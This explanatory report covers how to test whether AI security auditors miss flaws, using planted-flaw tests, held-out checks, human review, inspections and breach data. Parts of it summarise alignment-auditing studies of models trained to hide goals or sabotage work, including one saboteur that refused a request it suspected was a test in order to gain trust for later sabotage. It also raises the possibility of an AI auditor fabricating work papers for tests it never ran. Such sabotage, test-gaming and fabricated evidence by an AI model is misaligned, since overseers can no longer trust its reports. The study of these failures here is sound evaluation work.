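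*AppliedScientist* (2026) tried to distinguish real improvement from gaming in research papers. An AI system revised 30 papers using one AI reviewer's feedback, and that reviewer's average score rose from 5.37 to 6.53. Scores from a second reviewer, whose feedback the system never saw, also trended upward. If the system had only learned the first reviewer's biases, the second reviewer's scores should have risen less or not at all, unless the two reviewers shared those biases.

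#### Held-out checks and recorded attempts

An auditor can use the same idea by keeping some checks out of the version that companies practise on. The requirements should stay public, since a company can't follow a rule it hasn't seen, but the auditor can hide which servers it will examine, which dates it will ask about and how it will test a claim. A supplier that has polished its backup policy would then have to restore the backup from a date the auditor picks. If such checks caught 80% of the flawed companies that had passed by rehearsing, the 64% in the example would fall to 13%. Hidden checks become less useful as companies learn them, so the auditor has to keep replacing them.

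The vendor could also record every attempt and include the number in the final report, since repeated attempts make a pass less reliable. Suppose 10 of 100 companies have a disqualifying flaw, and the 90 sound ones always pass. If each company gets one attempt, and a flawed company has a 5% chance of passing, about 0.6% of passes are false. If flawed companies get 20 independent attempts, about 6.7% of passes are false, roughly twelve times the share with one attempt.

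The number of attempts can mislead without a record of what changed between them. A company that failed 19 times may be very secure by the end if it repaired a server after each failure, but if it edited only its documents, the hospital has good reason to doubt the pass. The record should therefore show whether each change was to a system or to its description. A company could still avoid the record by practising on a different AI model, though how much it would learn depends on how similar the two models' mistakes are.

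### When similar models write and judge the evidence

Different language models tend to make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even when different companies made them. More accurate AI auditors may therefore have more blind spots in common.

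This matters when a company uses a model to write its evidence. Suppose the payroll supplier's model drafts a backup procedure that leaves out the decryption keys. If the AI auditor runs on the same model, it may find the procedure complete, because it would have written the same one. Kim and colleagues found this pattern when they used one model's answers to mark another's. The marking model accepted wrong answers that matched its own, and so overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company. In the experiment with data science projects, models scored their own final work about 9 percentage points higher than other graders did. The supplier may not be trying to cheat, but one that wanted an easy pass could choose a writing model to match the auditor's.

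More recent measurements suggest that different models still make the same mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) studied Jev, a specialised grading model that returns probabilities and writes no text. Three ordinary language models repeated the errors Jev was most confident about 96% of the time, compared with 50% if their errors had been independent. More expensive models from the same vendors repeated them too. But an "error" here means disagreeing with human graders, who may have followed unwritten conventions that no model could know, so the true overlap in mistakes could be smaller.

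*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of models from three companies, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between those of human forecasters.

Adding more AI auditors therefore helps less than multiplying their miss rates would suggest. In Tan and colleagues' experiment, each of the four models missed about 56% of the fake pictures. If their errors had been independent, about 10% of the fakes would have gotten past all four models, but 39% did.

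A hospital that wants a second opinion should still prefer an auditor built on another company's model, but a test that doesn't depend on a language model's judgement would help more. Restoring the supplier's backup on a clean machine would reveal that the keys are missing, whichever model wrote or approved the procedure. Controls that consist of human judgement, such as careful access reviews, have no equivalent test.

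People can catch some of the pictures that models misjudge, because they make different mistakes. In Tan and colleagues' experiment, most models were wrong but most people were right on about 19% of all the pictures. Both groups were wrong on another 15%, and only checking where the picture came from could have settled the matter.

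## Can planted flaws show what an auditor misses?

Planted flaws can show what an auditor misses, but only for the kinds of flaws that a tester thinks to plant. In the payment card industry, researchers planted flaws in an online shop and found that all six scanning services they tried would certify it with serious flaws still in place. In similar tests, AI auditors missed between about 20% and nearly 90% of the flaws, but they were examining AI models, program code and test tasks, not a company's security.

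### Why an auditor's own report can't reveal its misses

Suppose an AI auditor reports 15 flaws at the payroll supplier. A second person can check those findings and throw out any false alarms, but the report would look the same whether the supplier had 15 flaws or 60.

The compliance software vendor Vanta ran into this problem in *Can AI Write Compliant Code, and to What Extent?* (2026), a study that had Claude models write small programs and scored them against requirements derived from SOC 2. A simple text-matching program scored them first, and a person checked every failure it reported. The first list of dangerous mistakes had four items, none of which appeared in the first 16 programs. Vanta suspected the list was incomplete, added five more kinds of mistake, and found three serious flaws in the same files. One was a debugging tool that let outsiders run commands on the server.

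A fourth flaw, in a later program, was a database set to discard its data when deleted. The scoring program had passed it. Someone found the flaw only because, for the newest model, they also checked the items that had passed. Nobody did this for the first 16 programs, so they may contain more false passes.

Comparing two auditors' lists gives a rough estimate of how many flaws both missed. Suppose one auditor finds 89 flaws, another finds 85, and 73 are on both lists. The second auditor found 82% of the first one's flaws (73 of 89). If it also found 82% of all flaws, there are about 104 (85 ÷ 0.82). The two lists together contain 101, so about three are on neither list.

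These figures come from a real test in *How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work* (Tal, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which compared an AI code reviewer with a rule-based scanner on programs with 108 known flaws. Seven of the flaws were missed by both, more than twice the estimate. The method underestimates the number missed when some flaws are hard for both auditors to find.

A tester who plants flaws knows in advance which ones the auditor should find. The tester adds them to a working system, confirms that each one is real and records where it is. The auditor then examines the system without seeing that record, and the tester counts the planted flaws missing from its report. The tester also needs systems without planted flaws, because an auditor that flags everything would otherwise get a perfect score. Planting flaws in pairs, as in the paired-case experiment, could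 also show whether an auditor looks beyond its checks.

### Six scanning services and a shop with 35 flaws

In *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2019) used planted flaws to test the services that run the quarterly PCI DSS scans of online shops. For most small shops, the only other assessment is a questionnaire they fill in themselves.

The researchers built an online shop with customer accounts, a shopping cart and a checkout, and put 35 flaws in it. Six involved how the shop stored data, such as keeping customers' card security codes, and nobody can see these flaws from outside. A scanner could test for the other 29 remotely, and the rules required a shop to fix 26 of those before it could pass.

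Each service first scanned the shop with every flaw in place. The researchers then fixed only what the service required, ordered another scan and counted the flaws that remained once the shop had passed. The services' list prices ranged from about $250 to $2,995 a year. For the two most expensive, the researchers used free trials with the same features as the paid versions.

| Service | List price | Approved by the PCI council | Found, out of 29 | Miss rate | Flaws left on the certified shop |
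|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $2,190 a year | Yes | 21 | 28% | 7 |
| 1 and 4 | $2,995 and $495 a year | Yes | 17 | 41% | 18 |
| 5 | $250 a year | Yes | 16 | 45% | 15 |
| 6 | $59 a quarter | No | 16 | 45% | 20 |
| 3 | $67 a month | No | 7 | 76% | 25 |

Services 1 and 4 share a row because they used the same scanning system, so a customer paying $2,995 got the same result as one paying $495.

No service reported that the shop sent sensitive information, such as login details, without encryption. None found either of the two SQL injection flaws, which let an attacker type database commands into a login form. The shop's logs recorded between about 24,000 and 147,000 requests per scan, and many of these were attempts to find such flaws.

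The services also let through flaws that they had found. All of them noticed that the shop's database accepted connections from the internet, which should mean automatic failure, but only services 2 and 5 required a fix. Services 1 and 4 found one more flaw than service 5, yet the shop they certified still had three more flaws than the one service 5 certified, because they didn't insist on repairs. A miss rate doesn't capture this, so a test of an AI auditor should score its verdict as well as its list of findings.

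#### The scan of 1,203 live shops

Rahaman and colleagues then built their own scanner to look for the same flaws in real shops. It ran 17 of the 29 tests, leaving out any that might disrupt a live website. Of 1,203 shops, 1,031 (86%) had at least one violation that should have disqualified them, and 520 (43%) had two or more. The scanner seems to have been accurate, since the researchers checked its results for 100 of the shops by hand and found one false alarm among 232 findings.

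The violations varied a lot in how dangerous they were. The most common, at 63% of shops, was loading scripts without a check that would reveal tampering. Only 5% had a database open to the internet. The researchers also assumed that the shops had passed a scan, since banks require one, but didn't confirm it for each shop. Some may have changed their settings after the last scan, or their banks may not have looked at the results. The test shop is therefore better evidence about the scanners than the 86% figure is.

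The study tested scanners from 2019, and both the products and PCI DSS have changed since, so the miss rates may no longer hold. But it also suggests that a scanner can pass one test with planted flaws and still miss many in another. To win approval, four of the six services had already passed a test on a system that the PCI council supervised. They then missed between 28% and 45% of the flaws in a different test system. The council's test leaves out flaws that score below 4 out of 10 for severity, but only one of the 29 flaws scored that low, so this explains few of the misses.

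### Why accuracy is a poor score

Suppose 200 of 1,000 companies each have one disqualifying flaw. One auditor passes every company. Another misses 20% of the flaws and fails 5% of the sound companies.

| | Passes everybody | Misses 20%, with 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed companies caught | 0 of 200 | 160 of 200 |
| Sound companies failed | 0 of 800 | 40 of 800 |
| Passes issued | 1,000 | 800 |
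| False passes | 200 (20% of passes) | 40 (5% of passes) |
| Correct verdicts | 80% | 92% |

The first auditor does no work and is still right 80% of the time, because most companies are sound. Its 100% miss rate shows that it never catches a flaw.

The share of passes that are false also depends on how many of the audited companies are flawed. If only 20 of the 1,000 companies were flawed, the second auditor would issue 935 passes, of which 4 (0.4%) would be false. If 500 were flawed, 100 of its 575 passes (17%) would be false. A vendor could therefore report very few false passes because its customers are careful. A planted-flaw test measures the miss rate and the false alarm rate directly, and a customer can use those rates to estimate what share of its own suppliers' passes would be false.

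### How many flaws a test needs

An auditor that finds all 10 planted flaws may have been lucky. If its true miss rate is 5%, its chance of finding all of *n* flaws is

0.95ⁿ

An auditor that misses 5% of flaws has a 60% chance of finding all of them when 10 are planted. The chance first falls below 5%, to 4.8%, when 59 are planted. To claim a miss rate below 5% with 95% confidence, an auditor must therefore find all 59. The same calculation gives the other rows below.

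| Flaws planted, all found | The miss rate is below (with 95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Even a scanner that had found all 29 flaws in the test shop could have claimed only a miss rate below 10%.

Good auditors can often fail a test that requires a perfect score. One with a true miss rate of 2% would find all 59 flaws only 30% of the time. A test of 93 flaws can allow one miss and still support the same claim, and a test of 181 can allow four. The same auditor would pass the 181-flaw test about 70% of the time.

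The formula assumes that each flaw is an independent trial. Planting the same bad SSH setting on 59 servers tests the auditor on the same problem 59 times, and an agent that misreads the setting could miss every one. The planted flaws should also be a fair sample of the kinds that matter, which no calculation can guarantee.

The same arithmetic applies to false alarms. *BACGUARD* (2026), which describes a program that blocks web requests exceeding a user's permissions, reports no false alarms in 1,732 realistic requests. It concludes that the true rate is below 0.22%, slightly more cautious than the 0.17% from the formula above. Even a rate this low matters in an audit, which can involve hundreds of checks. If each of 250 checks had a 0.22% chance of a false alarm, and the errors were independent, 42% of companies with nothing wrong would get at least one. To keep that share to 5%, the rate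 per check would have to be about 0.02%.

### Planted-flaw tests of AI auditors

#### Agents that audit AI models

The earliest of these tests come from alignment auditing, which looks for hidden or unwanted behaviour in AI models. Researchers train a model to misbehave in a known way, and an auditing agent then tries to find the flaw.

In 2025, Anthropic's *building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* described tests of three such agents. The first investigated a model that researchers had trained to pursue a secret goal. It found the goal in 13% of attempts, and often failed because it fixed on an early theory. Running many copies and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%. The second agent wrote tests for a named behaviour, and in 88% of runs its test distinguished models with the behaviour from those without it. The 88% figure does not separate misses from false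 alarms.

The third agent searched for anything worrying and found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. With only 10 to find, its true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The agent also produced many suspicious conversations that a person had to sort through, and Anthropic doesn't report a false alarm rate.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) ran a larger test with 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as quietly favouring Russia's interests or inventing citations. An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and then submitted ten guesses at its hidden behaviour, succeeding if any guess was right. The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone, and 58% with the best extra tool, in which a second model wrote many varied openings for the target model to continue.

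Some tools went unused or made the agent do worse. In two thirds of the runs that offered a simpler version of the best tool, the agent never tried it. When the agent received summaries from another auditing program, its success rate fell to 30.9% because it spent its time on that program's suggestions and explored less on its own. An AI security auditor could have the same trouble with a scanner, so a tester should test the agent and its tools together.

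AuditBench can't be used to measure a false alarm rate, because every model had a planted behaviour and wrong guesses weren't penalised. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) gave an auditor three models trained to sabotage Anthropic's work and two clean models, without revealing which were which. An automated agent alone exposed one of the three saboteurs. A human researcher who read the agent's most suspicious transcripts identified all three and cleared the other two models.

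Clearing two clean models is weak evidence of a low false alarm rate, because an auditor that wrongly flagged half of all clean models would still clear both a quarter of the time.

The agent's notes on individual conversations almost always flagged the sabotage, but its final summaries, which covered about 2,100 conversations per model, left it out for two of the three saboteurs. A security auditor that reads every access record could lose findings in the same way. Testers should therefore score the final report the customer receives, and keep the working notes to find out where the auditor dropped a missed flaw.

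#### BenchGuard and real flaws

*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces BenchGuard, a tool for auditing the tasks researchers use to test AI agents. It uses a language model to compare a task's instructions, reference answer, scoring program and computer set-up, and to report contradictions. In one task, the instructions required chemical formulas but the scoring program checked for drug names.

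The researchers used real flaws for their main test. Experts had reviewed 50 bioinformatics tasks and corrected 24 separate flaws in 17 of them. The best single model exactly identified 13 of these flaws, a miss rate of 46%. Five models together identified 20, for under $15 in total. If the models had made independent mistakes, all five would have missed only about one of the 24 flaws, but they missed four.

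Of the five models' 383 findings, 272 matched none of the experts' corrections. These can't all count as false alarms, because although most were minor or debatable complaints, 24 pointed to five contradictions that looked real. In one, the model answer dropped two samples from the data without saying so, which all five models noticed but the experts had not recorded. An answer key of real flaws is realistic, but it leaves out whatever the experts overlooked, so it can't give a reliable false alarm rate.

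A second test shows why someone other than the auditor should supply the answer key. BenchGuard's five models together exactly identified 11 of 12 flaws in another set of tasks, but BenchGuard's own audit had already found those 12. The people who wrote the tasks confirmed that the flaws were real but could not confirm how many others BenchGuard had missed, so Tu and colleagues don't treat the figure as an independent miss rate.

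#### AI code reviewers

The test by Tal and colleagues comes closest to security auditing. It used 20 web applications with 108 flaws that an outside attacker could exploit. Some of the applications were insecure on purpose, and the researchers planted other flaws with the help of AI models. Claude Code, a coding agent, running on the model Opus 5, found 85 of the flaws and missed 21%. A rule-based scanner found 89. The researchers all work for Snyk, which sells that scanner, but they say the gap is too small to distinguish from chance.

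Some of the AI reviewer's misses came from its instructions. Claude Code's built-in review leaves out one kind of flaw and reports two others only when it is extremely confident. It found 9 of the 20 flaws of those three kinds, while the same model with a general audit prompt found 16. A customer who saw only the first result might have blamed the model instead of the instructions.

The miss rate also depends heavily on the scoring rule. Another AI reviewer, Codex Security with GPT-5.6 Sol, named the right file for 80 of the 108 flaws but gave the right lines for only 34. Its miss rate is therefore 26% if naming the file is enough and 69% if the lines must be right. A sensible rule for a security audit might be to count a flaw as found only if an engineer could find and fix it using the report.

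#### How these tasks differ from a security audit

None of these miss rates carries over to a SOC 2 audit. The AI reviewers were given all the source code, while a security auditor has to work out which servers exist and which documents are out of date. In AuditBench, the agent knew each model had something to find. A security auditor checks hundreds of controls, most of them sound, so false alarms matter more. Many of the auditor's judgements also depend on approvals and policies, and the audited company may be trying to hide something.

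A proper test would give the AI auditor a copy of a whole company, including its servers, tickets, staff records and policies. Good flaws to plant would include a shared administrator account, an expired exception and a backup that nobody can restore.

### When planted flaws are unlike real ones

Planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their models, since an odd behaviour trained into a model may leave clearer traces than one that develops by itself. The method of planting also affected the results. Averaged over all the tools, agents found 51% of the behaviours in the easiest group of models and 22% in the hardest. Both groups had the same 14 behaviours and differed only in how the researchers had taught the behaviours and trained the models to conceal them.

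In a security audit, a tester might plant a flaw by adding a line that allows root logins, which takes a minute and is easy to spot. Real flaws often develop over time, as when a contractor gets temporary access, somebody extends it because the project runs late, and the account still works two years later. Testers can make planted flaws more realistic by copying flaws from penetration tests and breach investigations, including the surrounding paperwork, and by having several people plant them in different ways. They can also run the auditor on old systems where experts have since found real flaws, as Tu and colleagues did, and compare its miss rates on real and planted flaws.

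The overall share of flaws an auditor finds also depends on the mix of flaws planted, so testers should publish a separate miss rate for each kind. The best scanner in the payment card study found 19 of the 21 network and system flaws but only 2 of the 8 flaws in the shop's own web pages, or 72% overall. If half of the flaws in real shops were in their own web pages, it would find only about 58%. A customer who knows both miss rates can do this calculation for the systems it cares about.

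### When the answers leak

A test can become less reliable after it is published. Rahaman and colleagues put their flawed shop online for anyone to download, and Tal and colleagues did the same with their applications and answer key. Publication lets other researchers check the work, but the answers may end up in the training data of later language models. Developers can also tune an agent to a test without meaning to. Anthropic developed and tested its first agent on the same model, which had a secret goal, and warns that the results may therefore be unrepresentative.

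The PCI council told Rahaman and colleagues that it constantly changes its tests so that scanning vendors can't game them. An organisation that tests AI auditors could likewise write new flaws for every round and publish the old ones afterwards. It should not reuse a flaw after one test, because if an agent runs on its vendor's computers, the vendor may have a record of everything the agent saw.

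Comparing an auditor's results on published and new flaws can show whether it has already learned the published ones. Suppose it finds 57 of 60 published flaws (95%) but only 42 of 60 new ones of the same kinds and difficulty (70%). Chance would rarely produce such a large gap, so the auditor has probably learned the published flaws, and 70% is the better guide to its work on a real company.

### When the auditor recognises a test

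A shop with 35 flaws, no customers and a newly registered web address doesn't look like a real business. A scanner with fixed rules would run the same checks anyway, but an AI auditor might notice the difference and work more carefully than usual.

Language models sometimes reason about whether they are being tested. In the experiment by Treutlein and colleagues, one of the saboteurs faced pressure to release another AI model without permission. It wrote in its reasoning that the request might be a test, in which case refusing would earn it trust and more freedom for sabotage later, and it refused. That model was the subject of an audit, and none of these studies measured whether an AI auditor behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested.

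More realistic tests are one remedy. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) scored audit conversations on realism, meaning how hard they were to tell apart from real use of a model. Giving the auditing agent instructions, tools and program code from real products raised the average score from 4.6% to 32.8%. This didn't significantly change how often the audited models cheated on their tasks. Recognising the test may have had little effect on cheating, or the conversations may still have been too artificial.

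Testers can also hide planted flaws in the auditor's ordinary work. Suppose an audit firm uses an AI auditor for 1,000 companies a year. An outside tester could add 20 invented companies, built from copies of real systems with the personal data replaced, and plant three different flaws in each. If the auditor found all 60 flaws, that would support a claim that its miss rate is below 5%. The tester should keep the copies off the internet so that attackers can't use the flaws. The tester should also add some invented companies with no planted flaws, so that the auditor can't assume there is always something to find.

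The tester could then run an announced test with flaws of the same kinds. If the auditor missed 3% of the flaws in the announced test and 15% in the hidden one, the hospital should expect its payroll supplier's audit to miss about 15% of such flaws.

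## Can human review, inspections or breach records expose a poor auditor?

Human review, inspections and breach records can each expose some poor auditing. But human reviewers and inspectors mostly see paperwork, and breach records arrive late and must cover thousands of companies to be useful. The quickest way to find false passes among real companies is to re-audit a random sample and try to break into some of the companies in it.

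Unlike tests with planted flaws, human review, inspections and breach records use an auditor's work on real companies. Most of the evidence comes from financial audits and from experiments on people using AI for other tasks, so it applies to AI security auditors only by analogy.

### Human sign-off

The simplest check is to have a person approve the AI auditor's conclusions, as the payment card industry expects. The PCI Security Standards Council tells assessors in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence in PCI Assessments* (2025) that AI is a tool and cannot be an assessor. AI may read documents and logs, transcribe interviews and draft the report. It should not decide whether a company meets a requirement, interpret complex requirements, carry out on-site inspections or authorise the report's release. The lead assessor and their firm remain responsible for mistakes.

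The council also wants firms to test their AI tools on cases with known answers, compare the results with manual assessments, and have someone who didn't build the tool check its accuracy. If the audited company uses AI to monitor its own compliance, the assessor can't rely on that AI's judgement and must take independent samples. But the council sets no maximum miss rate and endorses no AI products, so each firm decides whether its own AI is accurate enough.

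British financial auditors have similar rules. Their regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), states in *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026) that "the human auditor is always accountable". The guidance itself, *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026), suggests that a reviewer may need to form an independent view and compare it with the AI's output. In one example, an AI tool summarises a company's board minutes, but the auditor still has to read them. Umesh's *FRC issues guidance on AI use and auditor independence* (2026) reports that the FRC added guidance in November 2026 on how firms can stay independent when they use AI.

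American rules are less specific. Older standards still largely govern AI audit tools, according to CalCPA's *AI Standard Setting Regulation in Audit Part 1*. The AICPA has published a practice aid on audit firms' own use of AI (listed in Journal of Accountancy's *Performing an audit*). It is also revising the general standards behind SOC 2 reports. The drafts would strengthen the provisions on evidence and risk assessment, but the AICPA had not issued a final standard by 22 August 2026, according to Bright Defense's *AICPA Advances 2026 Attestation Changes for SOC 2* (2026).

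These rules establish who is to blame for a bad audit, but the reviewer may still miss one. A partner who signs 200 conclusions in a four-hour afternoon has an average of 72 seconds for each.

#### Why reviewers accept wrong answers

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and to discount evidence against it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that people may follow incorrect advice or overlook a problem because the machine didn't flag it. Overlooked problems are especially hard to avoid in an audit, because if the AI auditor never examined a forgotten server, the list of conclusions a partner reviews won't mention it.

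The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, or when they viewed AI favourably. An audit reviewer may be able to approve a pass with one click, but rejecting it means opening the evidence, writing up a finding and arguing with the client.

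Asking the AI to explain itself may not help reviewers spot its mistakes. In an experiment cited in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. Their decisions were no more accurate than when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. However, *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the answer was much easier than doing the task alone. An AI auditor that rules on whether a server allows root logins should therefore show the server's output beside its verdict, so that a reviewer can check it in seconds. Reviewers have no such shortcut for checking a judgement that managers review access rights carefully.

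Professional auditors may do better than these experiments suggest. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies but not in four others. Many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task, while experts doing realistic work showed much weaker bias or none. But *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) mentions a study in which dermatologists, despite their expertise, became less accurate after seeing an AI's wrong answer. An auditor on a low fixed fee also has the same reason to hurry as an online worker paid by the task.

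A firm can test its reviewers by giving them some conclusions it knows are wrong. Suppose an AI auditor drafts 200 conclusions, and 20 of them wrongly pass a control. The reviewer corrects 12 of the 20 but also overturns 9 of the 180 correct conclusions. Missed flaws fall from 20 to 8, but total wrong conclusions fall only from 20 to 17. The firm would overlook the nine new mistakes if it counted only the errors the reviewer caught.

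Another remedy is to have reviewers reach their own decision before they see the AI's, which has reduced over-reliance on AI in experiments. This takes longer, and the audit firm decides how much time reviewers get. The firm also chooses the reviewers and doesn't have to publish how many errors they catch.

#### Do firms measure what their tools do?

The *Thematic Review* (2025) by the FRC, the UK regulator, found that none of Britain's six largest audit firms formally measured how automated tools affected the quality of their financial audits. All six tested tools before using them, but afterwards they mostly counted how many teams used the more popular ones, typically to manage software licences. Only two recorded a tool's limitations when they approved it.

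The finding covers automated tools in general. The firms supplied their information in 2024, when they used generative AI in tools such as chatbots that help staff, but not yet to gather audit evidence.

The FRC's *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026*, published in July 2026, reports that some firms now use generative AI to perform audit procedures and write documentation, though FRC inspectors saw little of this in the past year's audits. The FRC plans to review how the largest firms govern and monitor generative AI. A short search in early December 2026 did not find that review, so it is unclear whether the firms have started measuring how generative AI affects audit quality.

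### Inspecting the audit file

In an inspection, someone outside the audit firm checks its work. The PCAOB, which inspects the auditors of American public companies, chooses some audits by risk and others at random, and the firms can't influence the choice. Its inspectors focus on the most difficult or important parts of each audit, reading the work papers and interviewing the people who did the work. A deficiency generally means that the auditor did not gather enough evidence to support its opinion.

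Inspection results can reveal large differences between audit firms. In the 2025 inspections, the PCAOB found serious deficiencies in 34% of BDO's audits and 33% of Grant Thornton's, compared with 8% at the four biggest firms combined, according to Thomson Reuters' *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results*. Smaller differences are less informative. Ernst & Young's 5% and KPMG's 13% amount to about three and eight audits out of 64, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

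The four biggest firms' combined rate was 26% in 2023 and 20% in 2024, then fell to 8%. Ernst & Young's fell from 28% to 5% in a single year. According to the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), the odds of such a fall happening by chance are about 1 in 6,000. The firm may have improved its audits, but it may also have improved only its files, or the inspectors may have picked easier audits or become more lenient.

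An audit file can also be in order when the verdict is wrong. Suppose an AI auditor examines 40 of the payroll supplier's servers, saves every command with its output, and links each one to a requirement. The supplier has a 41st server, missing from its inventory, that accepts root logins with a guessable password. An inspector who reads the file will find it complete, and interviewing the partner won't help, because the partner doesn't know about the server either. An AI auditor might even write convincing work papers for tests it never ran, so inspectors should ask for the servers' own logs.

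A poor audit file doesn't prove that the verdict was wrong. Only one of the 312 audits that the PCAOB reviewed in 2025 led to a restatement, a correction of the company's published accounts, according to the Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports*. The centre represents the audit industry and has an interest in playing down deficiencies, and restatements don't include errors that nobody finds. Still, a firm's deficiency rate is a poor estimate of how many of its verdicts are wrong.

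The PCAOB's new board plans to inspect firms' overall systems of quality control instead of looking for deficiencies in particular audits, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*. Inspectors would then examine audit verdicts less directly. But this approach could suit AI auditors, because one badly tested model can cause the same mistake at every client, and an inspector might find the problem in the vendor's test records.

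How inspectors choose audits also affects what they learn. The FRC inspected 116 audits in its 2025/26 cycle and chose most of them for their risk or their importance to the market. At the six largest firms it added a sample of lower-risk audits, and it found no significant difference in quality between the two groups. With AI auditors the difference might be large, because a model may do well on ordinary companies and badly on unusual ones, and inspectors would notice this only if they sampled both.

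#### Peer review of SOC 2 audits

No regulator like the PCAOB inspects SOC 2 audits. The nearest equivalent is the AICPA's peer review, in which a firm receives a pass, a pass with deficiency or a fail, according to SOC 2 Auditors' *How Does AICPA Peer Review Affect SOC 2 Audit Firm Quality?*

According to the Journal of Accountancy, the AICPA warned peer reviewers in May 2026 that reading one SOC 2 file is often not enough. If a firm finishes audits suspiciously fast or shows other signs of risk, the reviewer may pick about five audits led by different partners and compare the reports. Identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests suggest that the firm did not adapt its work to each client, as professional standards require. In some cases an expert also checks the reviewer's conclusion.

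Reviewing five files is enough to expose a firm that copies all its reports, as the anonymous post alleges Delve's auditors did, but it is less likely to reveal occasional failures. If one audit in ten is bad, five randomly chosen files will all be sound 59% of the time (0.9⁵). AI could also make copying harder to spot, because a language model can describe the same skipped test differently in every report.

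### Repeating the audit

Re-performance, in which a second auditor repeats the work, can reveal flaws that the first auditor left out of its file. The second auditor should not know the first one's verdict, because it might defer to it. *Trusting the Tool* tests whether language models that look for software vulnerabilities defer too much to a scanner's assurances, and whether it helps to make them commit to an answer before they see the scanner's.

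The second auditor can either judge the first one's saved evidence or collect its own. Using saved evidence is quicker and avoids arguments about settings that have changed since the audit. But it exposes only errors of judgement, so the second auditor would also miss the 41st server. Collecting new evidence takes longer and needs the company's cooperation, but it may reveal things the first auditor never looked at. A compromise is to judge the saved evidence again for many companies and collect new evidence for a few.

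The FRC suggests having one language model review another's work, and thinks even the same model can provide a meaningful review if it gets different instructions. But language models often make the same mistakes as each other, so a human reviewer would be safer, though more expensive.

#### Why agreement is not accuracy

Suppose 100 of 1,000 companies have a disqualifying flaw. Two auditors each pass all 900 sound companies and fail 80 of the flawed ones. How often they agree depends on whether they miss the same 20.

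| Which flawed companies they miss | Both fail | Only one fails | Both pass | Same verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their mistakes are independent | 64 | 32 | 4 | 96.8% |
| Half of their misses are the same | 70 | 20 | 10 | 98.0% |
| All of their misses are the same | 80 | 0 | 20 | 100% |

The auditors agree most often when the second audit adds nothing to the first. A vendor could truthfully advertise that its AI auditor agrees with an accounting firm 98% of the time, even if both had passed the same 10 flawed companies.

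Disagreements between the auditors are more useful. If their mistakes are independent, the auditors give different verdicts on 32 companies, and a person can examine each company to find out which verdict was right. That person shouldn't know which auditor gave which verdict. In this example, every disagreement means an auditor missed a flaw, but in practice some would be false alarms.

#### Attacking companies that passed

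Finding flaws that both auditors miss requires attacking the system, so penetration testers could try to break into a sample of companies that passed. An outsider should draw the sample at random, because a vendor would be tempted to offer its most secure clients.

Suppose 5% of the companies an auditor passes have a flaw that would let a tester in. A random sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one of these companies. If testers find only 70% of such flaws, the chance that they get into at least one company falls to 88%. At $15,000 per test, 60 tests would cost $900,000.

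The result is only a rough estimate of how many passed companies are insecure. If the testers got into three of the 60 (5%), the true rate could plausibly be between 1% and 14%.

As with the Target breach, a break-in is not always the auditor's fault. It counts against the auditor only if the weakness the attacker used broke the framework's rules and existed on the day of the audit. Customers still need to know about weaknesses that the framework doesn't prohibit or that appeared after the audit.

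The testers should also attack some companies that failed their audits. If they broke into those companies barely more often than those that passed, a pass would mean little, however carefully the auditor had applied the checks.

Audited companies have to agree to these attacks, which can disrupt a live service. Some would refuse, and those might be the least secure. A certification scheme could avoid this by making consent a condition of the certificate.

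### Comparing auditors by their clients' breaches

Customers want to know whether the companies an auditor passes go on to have fewer breaches. Insurers could compare auditors by the claims each auditor's clients later make, but breaches are rare, so the comparison would need data from many companies.

Suppose that each year 2% of one auditor's clients have a breach, compared with 3% of another's. A standard formula gives the number of companies needed in each group:

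n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two breach rates. The 1.96 keeps the chance of reporting a difference when none exists to 5%. The 0.84 gives the study 80% *power*, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. For rates of 2% and 3%, the result is

7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0291) ÷ 0.01² ≈ 3,800

| Yearly breach rates to tell apart | Companies needed per auditor |
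|---|---|
| 2% and 8% | 200 |
| 2% and 4% | 1,100 |
| 2% and 3% | 3,800 |
| 2% and 2.5% | 13,800 |

Insurers could therefore expose a terrible auditor that has a few hundred clients, but would struggle to rank the good ones. An auditor with 500 clients would need more than seven years to build up 3,800 yearly records.

#### Adjusting for size and industry

A fair comparison also has to account for each auditor's mix of clients. In this invented example, auditor A works mainly for large companies, which have more breaches.

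| | Auditor A | Auditor B |
|---|---|---|
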